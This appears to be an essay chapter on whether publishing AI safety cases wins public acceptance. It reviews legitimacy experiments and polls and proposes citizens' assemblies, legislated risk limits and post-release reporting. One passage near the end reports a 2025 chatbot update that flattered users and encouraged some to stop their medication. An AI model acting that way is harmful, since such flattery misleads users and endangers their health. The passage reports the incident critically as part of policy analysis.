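A company can be legally allowed to release a model without people believing that it was right to do so. Developers who publish safety cases presumably hope that their reasons will help convince people. Psychologists and political scientists have studied perceived legitimacy for decades, mostly with decisions about things like school rules and hospital budgets. They have found that giving reasons can make people more willing to accept a decision, but that openness sometimes makes them less willing.

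### Fair procedures and preferred outcomes

The American psychologist Tom Tyler did much to popularise the idea that people accept decisions they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later, for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly thought better of those authorities, and feeling fairly treated mattered more than getting the result they wanted. Researchers in this tradition emphasise a chance to state one's case, consistent treatment by unbiased officials, and respect.

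If the same were true of AI, a developer could win over many opponents of a release by explaining itself and listening to critics. But interviews can't easily show whether a fair procedure causes acceptance, because people who get what they want may call the procedure fair for that reason. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the outcome with 28 experiments in Sweden. They varied how an authority reached a decision and recorded whether each person had wanted that outcome.

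In most of the experiments, people read about an imaginary local decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In nine other experiments, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Everyone then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. The table shows the effects from four of the experiments on an acceptance scale from 0 to 1.

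| Decision | People | What the researchers varied | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols in schools | 312 adults | Referendum or expert officials | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Class money | 118 pupils | Whether pupils could discuss the choice before an expert made it | 0.02, not significant | 0.18 |
| Class money | 210 pupils | Whether the organiser of a vote was neutral or forced a second vote to help the losing side | 0.14 | 0.25 |
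| Local ban on begging | 1,001 adults | Referendum or elected council | 0.02, not significant | 0.42 |

The begging experiment used a random sample of Swedish adults, and its numbers show how both Tyler and his critics can be right. People who thought the process completely fair scored 0.467 higher on acceptance than people who thought it completely unfair. But a referendum raised perceived fairness by only 0.123, so this route could add only

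0.123 × 0.467 ≈ 0.06

to acceptance, and a small negative effect by other routes cancelled more than half of that. Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.258 and also raised acceptance directly by 0.295, for a total of

0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.42.

Perceived fairness matters a lot, but governments have trouble changing it because people judge a procedure partly by whether they like the result. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar preference for favourable outcomes in two more survey experiments.

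In the experiment where pupils could talk before an expert decided, having a say made them think the process fairer but no more willing to accept the decision. This is discouraging for a developer, because a company that consults critics and then releases the model anyway might get much the same reaction.

Esaiasson and colleagues mostly compared procedures that democracies already use. People who see little difference between a referendum and an elected council may see a large difference between a parliament and a company that sets its own risk limit. The rigged class vote fits this possibility, since it had the largest effect of any experiment that varied how fairly or openly people used a given procedure. The researchers also studied only specific decisions, and acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years.

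### When openness raises acceptance and when it lowers it

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has studied published reasons more directly. With colleagues, she asked upper secondary students to read about a school conference where representatives of students and teachers set rules on mobile phones and complaints against teachers. As de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe it, the students read one of five versions:

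- The representatives met in private and announced only their decisions.
- They met in private and then explained their reasons.
- They explained their reasons, and students could also watch the meeting by webcam.
- Students could watch, and they read an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and changed their minds.
- Students could watch, and they read an extract in which the representatives bargained and made threats.

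In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), students rated the version that gave no reasons for the decisions as the least fair. Explaining the decisions afterwards worked about as well as offering a webcam or showing the bargaining, and only the respectful debate did better. The researchers conclude that decision-makers can gain a good deal of acceptance just by carefully justifying what they decided behind closed doors. This is encouraging for developers, since a safety case mostly justifies a decision that the company made in private.

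The results were very different when the decision involved people's health. In another experiment, citizens read that health authorities would stop paying for fertility treatment so they could spend more on psychiatric care for teenagers. Some also read how the authorities had decided. De Fine Licht varied whether doctors or politicians made the decision, whether they had consulted a panel of citizens, and whether the newspaper article was positive or negative. People who had read nothing about the process trusted the health service most, even compared with those who had read a favourable account of the citizens' panel.

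De Fine Licht and Naurin's explanation is that people find some trade-offs taboo. Most of us know that a health service has to weigh lives against money, but we dislike watching someone do it. The researchers point out that this contradicts a common argument for explicit priority-setting, citing Daniels and Sabin, who want health bodies to be fully open about their reasons. Openness may still make a decision fairer, as Daniels and Sabin argue, even if it doesn't always make people happier with the decision.

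A later experiment tested the same idea with 1,032 people. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), some read about a council that closed a library to fund a nonprofit, and others about one that built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. People tended to accept the library decision when the council had made it in the open, even if they disagreed with it. But they were more willing to protest when the council had decided about road safety in the open than when it had only given its reasons afterwards. Even so, de Fine Licht thought some openness was always better than none. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, her dissertation based on five experiments, she concluded that justifications alone can be as good as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

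A safety case that states an acceptable-risk level makes this kind of trade-off explicit. The developer in the invented example would have to tell the public that it accepts a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of about 1,000 deaths in return for the model's benefits. Philosophers have good reasons to want that statement published, but it may well make people less willing to accept the decision. "Very low but not negligible" is vaguer and probably more comfortable to read, so a developer that cares mainly about public approval has a reason to use it instead of the number.

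Readers of a safety case also have no power to stop the release, which could make them less willing to accept it. De Fine Licht and Naurin review evidence that people react badly to being reminded that they have no say, and that having a say with little influence can annoy them more than having no say. They suggest that openness without a way to hold anyone to account could frustrate people in the same way.

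In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht reports an experiment with 1,099 people. Those who believed that a decision process was open thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. Their belief depended mostly on cues, such as an outside source describing the process as open, and much less on how open it really was. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. If people judge AI companies the same way, a headline about a company's candour could matter more than what the company discloses or redacts in its 50-page report.

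The timing of published reasons may matter less to the public than to philosophers. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, ran two survey experiments on school closures with large samples of Swedish adults. They considered how officials announce a decision, how they explain it, whether people can respond afterwards, and whether officials do anything to soften the harm. Their results suggest that taking such steps after a decision can raise its perceived legitimacy, no matter how officials made it. A developer could therefore gain acceptance by publishing a report weeks after release.

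### Experiments on AI

*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) applies these findings to public bodies that use AI. It uses an example from the British comedy *Little Britain*, in which an official types in a request and announces only that the "computer says no". If she showed the applicant an unreadable algorithm on her screen, she would be more open but just as absurd. The paper recommends that public bodies win acceptance by explaining the reasons for a decision and who is accountable for it, without opening up the whole process. This advice rests on theory and older experiments.

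Newer experiments on AI mostly concern decisions that a machine makes or helps to make, rather than a company's decision to release an AI system. The psychologist Pfeuffer and colleagues ran an online experiment with 929 people, in which an AI system allocated resources in four different situations. They varied whether the result was favourable and whether the system's transparency was low, balanced or high. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people found the system fair, trusted it, accepted it and wanted to use it. This closely matches the Swedish results.

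*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that more detail can reduce trust. Its 40 participants read news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust and subscriptions. Both notices made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed one. The sample was very small, and news articles are very different from risk reports. Still, readers who trust a company less and check its evidence more may be doing what the publicity requirement is meant to allow, so the result should not be counted simply as a failure of disclosure.

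General reassurance seems to do little to make people accept a decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, who gave citizens general information about ethical AI in government. The information hardly changed their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI were much better predictors of both. A developer that writes only that it takes safety seriously would probably get a similar response.

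Outside checks look more promising, though little of the evidence concerns AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, cites research from several industries in which audits consistently made an organisation's claims more credible than its own reports did. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, people most often liked the idea of labels from an unbiased third party. But they might not trust a system more when they see such a label.

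It may also matter which public body gives its approval. *Legitimizing Agencies* reports an American experiment in which participants judging government policies found an agency more legitimate when experts insulated from politics had the power, but not when the president was more involved. The experiment did not ask about AI, but if the result applies, approval from a regulator independent of ministers would do more for a developer's reputation than a private agreement with the White House.

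People may also accept a decision more readily if they understand why others wanted it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences related to policy questions, and displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display rated decisions as more legitimate, although every participant saw decisions that went against their own preferences. The study is small, but it suggests that people can accept decisions they disagree with. A developer could try something similar by explaining what patients or programmers hoped to gain from a model, but this would not help readers judge how likely a disaster was.

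### Polls on who should judge safety

Americans have much clearer views about AI companies than about any particular safety argument. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 14% chose Anthropic, 30% chose the US government, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Asked more generally who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

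Of the questions in these polls, the one about the final say comes closest to asking who has proper authority. The question about trust concerned a particular dispute, so the difference between 30% and 49% does not measure how many people trust a company's judgement more but still want officials to decide.

Support for checks before release is broader. In the same poll, 89% supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. In an earlier Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules. About half wanted the government to make rules for companies, and about half wanted companies to agree on shared rules (respondents could evidently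 choose both).

The size of these majorities depends partly on the options pollsters offer. Verasight's four answers on disclosure ranged from strong support to strong opposition and added up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as unsure. But when the same people were asked who should judge Anthropic's model and could say they had no opinion, more than half did. Some of the 89% probably had no firm view on disclosure either.

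The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives a clearer example of the effect of wording. The advocacy group found in June that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose safety standards instead. When voters had to choose between two policies, 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review, while 62% preferred standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the group describes a choice between mandatory safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI-made bioweapons, and no regulation, with all responsibility left to users. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%, but a more balanced description might have produced a smaller majority.

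The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September. Of those polled, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The poll followed the July attack on Hugging Face and came just after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction.

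This does not mean that people trust the government. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,330 people polled earlier in the year, in February and March, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Many Americans seem to want public officials to have powers over AI but doubt that the current officials will use them well.

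A developer could fairly object that none of the people polled had read its safety case. The polls measure what people think of AI companies in general, and cannot predict how they would respond to a particular set of reasons. A good argument might reassure someone who worries that companies are careless, but that person might worry more after learning that the company's monitors do not cover every use.

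### How to test a safety case on the public

No published experiment appears to have tested whether ordinary readers accept an AI model's release after reading a real safety case for it. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply. They would first ask a representative sample of adults whether they would want a company to release a powerful new model, because the Swedish experiments show how much that preference matters. Each person would then read that a company had released such a model and receive one of the texts below, adapted from a published safety case but attributed to an invented company.

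| What readers receive | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Only the news of the release | The starting level of acceptance |
| The company's assurance that the model is safe | Whether reassurance works without reasons |
| A one-page summary of a sound safety case that calls the risk "very low" | Whether reasons add anything to reassurance |
| The summary with the risk and the company's limit as numbers | Whether an explicit trade-off lowers acceptance |
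| The numerical summary with a serious flaw in its reasoning | Whether readers notice a bad argument |
| The numerical summary and an independent reviewer's agreement | The effect of outside review |
| The numerical summary and a regulator's approval | The effect of official permission |
| The numerical summary and a note that a citizens' panel helped set the limit | The effect of public involvement |

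Readers would then answer separate questions about whether the model was safe enough, whether the company was entitled to decide, and whether they accepted the release, because a single question about trust would mix these up. The researchers should also test whether readers understood the text, and give them a way to act on their view, such as signing a petition for or against the release, since ticking a box marked "accept" takes little effort.

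The sample would have to be large because the effects are likely to be small. Suppose that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and that answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 / 0.05)² = 392

people, or roughly 3,100 in all. A smaller group could be paid to read a complete report, to check whether a one-page summary produces the same reaction as the document it summarises.

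Even this experiment would share some weaknesses of the earlier ones. Reading a page about an invented company is not much like learning that a real one has exposed your family to a new danger. In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.27 to 0.53 when people only read about a decision, but by 0.11 to 0.36 when school classes decided about real money. The situations also differed in other ways, so stakes may not explain the gap, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people will react to a real launch as they do to a short text.

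The flawed summary is the most important part of the design. It could, for example, base the attack success rate on average attackers, as the invented developer might have done. If readers accepted the release just as readily after reading this version, their acceptance would not be evidence that a safety case was sound. Esaiasson and colleagues quote a warning by the psychologist Robert MacCoun that people's strong preference for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". A developer could run the same experiment privately and publish whichever version reassured people most. Winning approval this way would not give the company any right to decide how much risk its readers should bear.

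## What trials of democratic input show

Since 2023, AI developers and governments have asked thousands of people what they want from AI. These exercises are a form of democratic input, in which members of the public, or their representatives, help to set a rule or make a decision. Such input could give a developer more legitimacy than approval in a survey, because people who help to set a limit on risk have to some degree authorised it. But organisers have mostly asked how chatbots should behave. No trial appears to have asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept, or whether a company should release a particular model.

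### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, to see what would happen if ordinary people wrote the list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes.

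The team did not want a large group to outvote a small one on every question. It sorted people into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose that one group is twice as large as the other, and that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one like a rule. About 83% of all participants then support it, but its score is only

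0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

The team kept rules that scored above roughly 0.72, so it would have dropped this one. A rule needed much more than a majority to get in, but a few dissenters could still lose. In that sense, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is fair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule.

Anthropic trained one test model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first showed less social bias and did equally well at language and mathematics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research.

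### Ranking dangers for OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project came closer to the subject of safety cases in June 2023, when it asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in keeping the public safe from AI. Participants compared two possible endings to a sentence at a time and chose the more important one. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and reply to them. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings, but the five most popular all came from participants. People cared most about understanding AI and not relying on it too heavily, and then about having enough regulation. They ranked good oversight above protection from any specific danger.

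The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a plan for this and other pilots, promised that the results would inform OpenAI's tests and its criteria for releasing models. But a ranking of concerns can't establish how much risk is acceptable. Someone who worries more about misuse than about job losses has not said whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly attack is too high. The organisers also removed a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", because nobody could act on it. That made sense for an exercise meant to produce tests of models, but it removed the clearest way for participants to oppose AI altogether.

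OpenAI met six of the participants and replied in writing. The company agreed that overreliance needed more study, listed work it had already started, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It did not name any release criterion it would change.

A month before that exercise, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) states that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but it limits the grants to questions about model behaviour, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, because OpenAI could test different answers by adjusting a model. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and the results did not bind the company.

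OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants. One team found guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. But people's views often changed from day to day, and some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

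OpenAI then set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 that team asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement. Where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's staff drafted changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

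OpenAI's trial is the clearest case of public input changing a developer's rules. OpenAI admitted that it had not shown participants the final changes, and that they had judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. The second weakness would matter even more in choosing an acceptable level of risk, which consists almost entirely of weighing safety against benefits.

### Forums and citizens' assemblies

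Meta has run community forums since 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing materials, discuss the subject in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. Because they have time to learn and argue, their answers are better evidence of considered opinion than answers to an ordinary poll.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford University's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. They were judging a risk to an agent's own user, who can decline to use it, whereas a person killed in an attack that a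 model made possible would have had no choice about the risk.

Public bodies and universities have held broader discussions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* covers a panel that advised the European Commission. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on the largest programme, a series of online discussions called Global Dialogues.

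| Exercise | People who took part | Subject | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots | Advice to Meta's product and policy teams |
| Meta's forum, October 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How AI agents should treat users | Advice to Meta's product and policy teams |
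| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How people should use AI agents | Advice to the companies that took part |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 in over 70 countries | Hopes, fears and priorities for AI | Ideas for tests of models and for government policy |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 chosen at random, plus a survey of 734 | Privacy, transparency and human control | 20 proposals for policymakers |
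| European Citizens' Panel, autumn 2026 | About 150 chosen at random from all 27 EU countries | Democratic resilience, including AI | 23 recommendations to the Commission |

An American assembly came somewhat closer to addressing acceptable risk. Brookings says 40 randomly selected residents spent eight days discussing risk assessment and accountability, but they considered particular uses of AI, such as face recognition and healthcare. The Collective Intelligence Project says tests based on public priorities influenced companies' release planning in 2025, though its review doesn't describe any release that a company delayed or changed as a result. The organization hopes to make public input a standard part of release decisions by 2027.

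In its call for grants, OpenAI warned of "participation washing", which means consulting people to look democratic while ignoring them. The record does not show that any of these companies acted in bad faith. Meta credits an earlier forum with helping to bring its virtual worlds a tool that detects abusive speech, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec. But each company chose the question and decided afterwards which answers to use. A developer would be misleading the public if it cited these exercises as consent to a risk, since nobody asked the participants about one.

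### Who should set the limit

Public input would directly affect safety cases if it helped set the acceptable-risk level that developers must meet. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their products' safety. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to define intolerable risks "with input from trusted actors", which lets each company choose whom to trust. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and to check that companies respect them.

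Academics can contribute by pointing out when a threshold is impossible to measure, and campaigners by speaking up for people whom officials have overlooked. But the people at risk elected neither group, so the final decision should belong to a legislature, or to a regulator acting under its laws, after wide consultation.

The limit also has to be set before anyone sees a model's results. If officials set it afterwards, they could adjust it to let a popular model through or to keep a disfavoured company's model out. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or measures a risk.

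A citizens' assembly is a promising way to consult people about the limit. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that such assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, but not to diagnosing a technical fault or handling an emergency. Members could hear from developers, their critics and people who expect to benefit from new models. They could then compare two limits on the yearly chance that an attack kills 1,000 people, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and discuss which benefits they would give up or delay for the stricter one. The legislature would debate their recommendation and explain any departure from it.

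A randomly chosen citizens' assembly would decide how much risk is worth taking, and AI engineers have no special expertise in that. It would not estimate the risks itself, which is the best reply to the many people who doubt that its members would know enough. They would still need to understand what the risk estimates mean. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months before choosing model constitutions for government contractors. An assembly on risk could have similar training.

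Training could bias members, however. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the materials, and an industry expert might dwell on the benefits of fast release. Outside checks like Stanford's reduce this problem, but they cannot remove a harder one, which is that experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Members who hear one expert call a danger negligible and another call it likely may struggle to choose a limit without first deciding which expert is right. No trial has yet tested whether people can do this well.

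### Panels that do not match the public

Even a well-informed panel may differ from the population it is meant to represent. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor-quality answers in their pilot. Their question was about chatbots, but if a panel were setting a limit on catastrophic risk, the same filter would exclude people who bear the danger and may get none of the benefit. OpenAI's 2025 study required participants to read English, which had a similar effect.

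Organisers can do better by drawing names at random, paying people for their time and, as Meta does, helping with childcare and internet access. But some people will always decline, and those who accept may be more interested in AI or more trusting of institutions. Small panels also vary by chance. If 60 members of a 100-person panel prefer the stricter limit, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

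so support among the public could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, even with perfect random selection. With 40 members, the margin is about 15 percentage points.

These are good reasons not to let a panel make the final decision, but weaker reasons not to consult one, because even an imperfect sample of the public is more representative than a developer's leadership team. A legislature can compare the panel's advice with larger surveys and with submissions from groups the panel missed, and voters can hold the legislature responsible for the result.

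### Keeping up with new models

Developers release models every few months, but recruiting and training an assembly's members and hearing their views may take most of a year. If each model needed its own assembly, developers would have to either wait for it or release the model without it. But a limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack does not depend on which model creates the risk, so one assembly could advise on a limit that applies to every release for several years.

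In Frazier's proposal, the constitutions would last two years, and the government's AI testing centre could recall the council early if new capabilities made them inadequate. The same arrangement would suit a risk limit. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly agree in advance on what officials may do, so that they can act quickly within known bounds. The objection about speed has a good answer, except when a new kind of danger appears between assemblies. Officials would then have to apply an existing limit by analogy until they could consult people again.

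OpenAI's grant teams also observed that people's opinions changed. If people's answers change within a few days, a single survey is poor evidence of what they are willing to risk. An assembly that meets for weeks should produce steadier judgements, but testing this would require repeated assemblies.

### People in other countries

A national assembly would not solve the problem of risks that cross borders, because people abroad could not sit in it or vote for the legislature that followed its advice. This matters most if the United States sets the limit, as it could in practice for much of the industry.

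Organisers can consult people across borders. The European panel covered 27 countries, and Global Dialogues reached more than 70. But practical barriers remain. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that speech-recognition software worked poorly with major Filipino languages, which made it harder to record what participants said, though better software could solve that.

The lack of a common authority is much harder to solve. The European Commission can use its panel's advice because the EU has institutions that make law for all 27 countries. No institution makes law for everyone an AI model might harm. Governments could agree on a shared limit by treaty, but that might take years. Each could instead set its own limit for models available in its territory, but that would not protect people from a model released somewhere more permissive. Consulting people in other countries is better than ignoring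 them, but it does not authorise the risk on their behalf, and none of the proposals discussed here shows how to do that.

### From a public limit to a release

Once a public limit exists, the developer has to argue that its model meets it. Suppose that a legislature sets the limit at 1 in 100,000 a year. The invented developer's yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is then ten times too high. If it improves its safeguards so that 0.1% of the 100 attacks it expects each year get through, instead of 1%, the risk becomes

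100 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is exactly at the limit.

Independent reviewers would then check whether the new safeguards stop 99.9% of attackers, and whether the attackers who get through are more capable than average. If one in 1,000 of them succeeds, the risk is back to 1 in 10,000 and the model fails. Newman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty. A regulator could require the developer's central estimate to be no more than a tenth of the limit, so that one such mistake would not take the risk above the limit.

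Reviewers would report on the evidence without having to decide whether 1 in 100,000 is the right number. A regulator would then decide whether the developer had made its case.

This arrangement also best answers the worry that companies will consult the public and then ignore its advice, because they cannot legally ignore a limit that a legislature has adopted. No such law exists yet, and it would need a regulator able to enforce it, so the worry remains unanswered in practice. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee found that the country's regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor stop an unacceptably dangerous one. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee called for a new AI law and an independent oversight body, and wanted public consultation to settle the details of some prohibitions.

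### Contesting a release

A limit and a favourable review can still rest on a mistake, so people need a way to object once a model is in use. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system they first described in 2025. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model.

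Combining the reports is essential. Suppose users normally send 20 reports a week of a chatbot encouraging dangerous behaviour, and send 60 in the week after an update. No single report shows that the update is at fault. But if reports arrive independently, the weekly number should typically vary by only about √20, or between 4 and 5, so chance is a very poor explanation for a rise of 40. The administrator would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a news story that prompted more people to complain.

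Dai and colleagues compare two American systems that already collect public reports. Health agencies combine reports of harm after vaccination, and analysis of those reports helped show that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines was concentrated in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. Researchers have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

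AI users have already forced one company to reverse a release, even though they had no formal system for doing so. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter people and even encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that this worked partly because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. A fault that harms a small group in an undramatic way might never get the same attention.

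They also give a democratic argument for reporting. A government needs the continuing consent of its citizens, so they need a way to withdraw that consent. By analogy, public input before a model's release is not enough if people can't object to what the model does afterwards. This fits Lazar's demand that people be able to challenge those with power over them, provided that someone has to respond.

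Who runs the reporting system therefore matters. A developer has the most information and can fix faults immediately, but it can also ignore reports or keep them private. A nonprofit can publicise problems but may lack data, legal power and steady funding. A regulator could combine most of these advantages if the law let it demand the developer's records and restrict a model. Whoever runs the system will have to deal with false reports, organised campaigns and people who don't know they can complain.

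Reporting works best for harms that happen often and to people who notice them. It would do much less to reveal that too many attackers were getting past a developer's safeguards, because successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Security researchers, and ordinary users who get past the safeguards by accident, might report it, and enough reports would justify rechecking the developer's 1% figure. For catastrophic risks, where waiting for reports of harm is unacceptable, the regulator would also have to publish the safety case before release and allow a fixed period, perhaps a month, in which anyone could challenge it and receive an answer.
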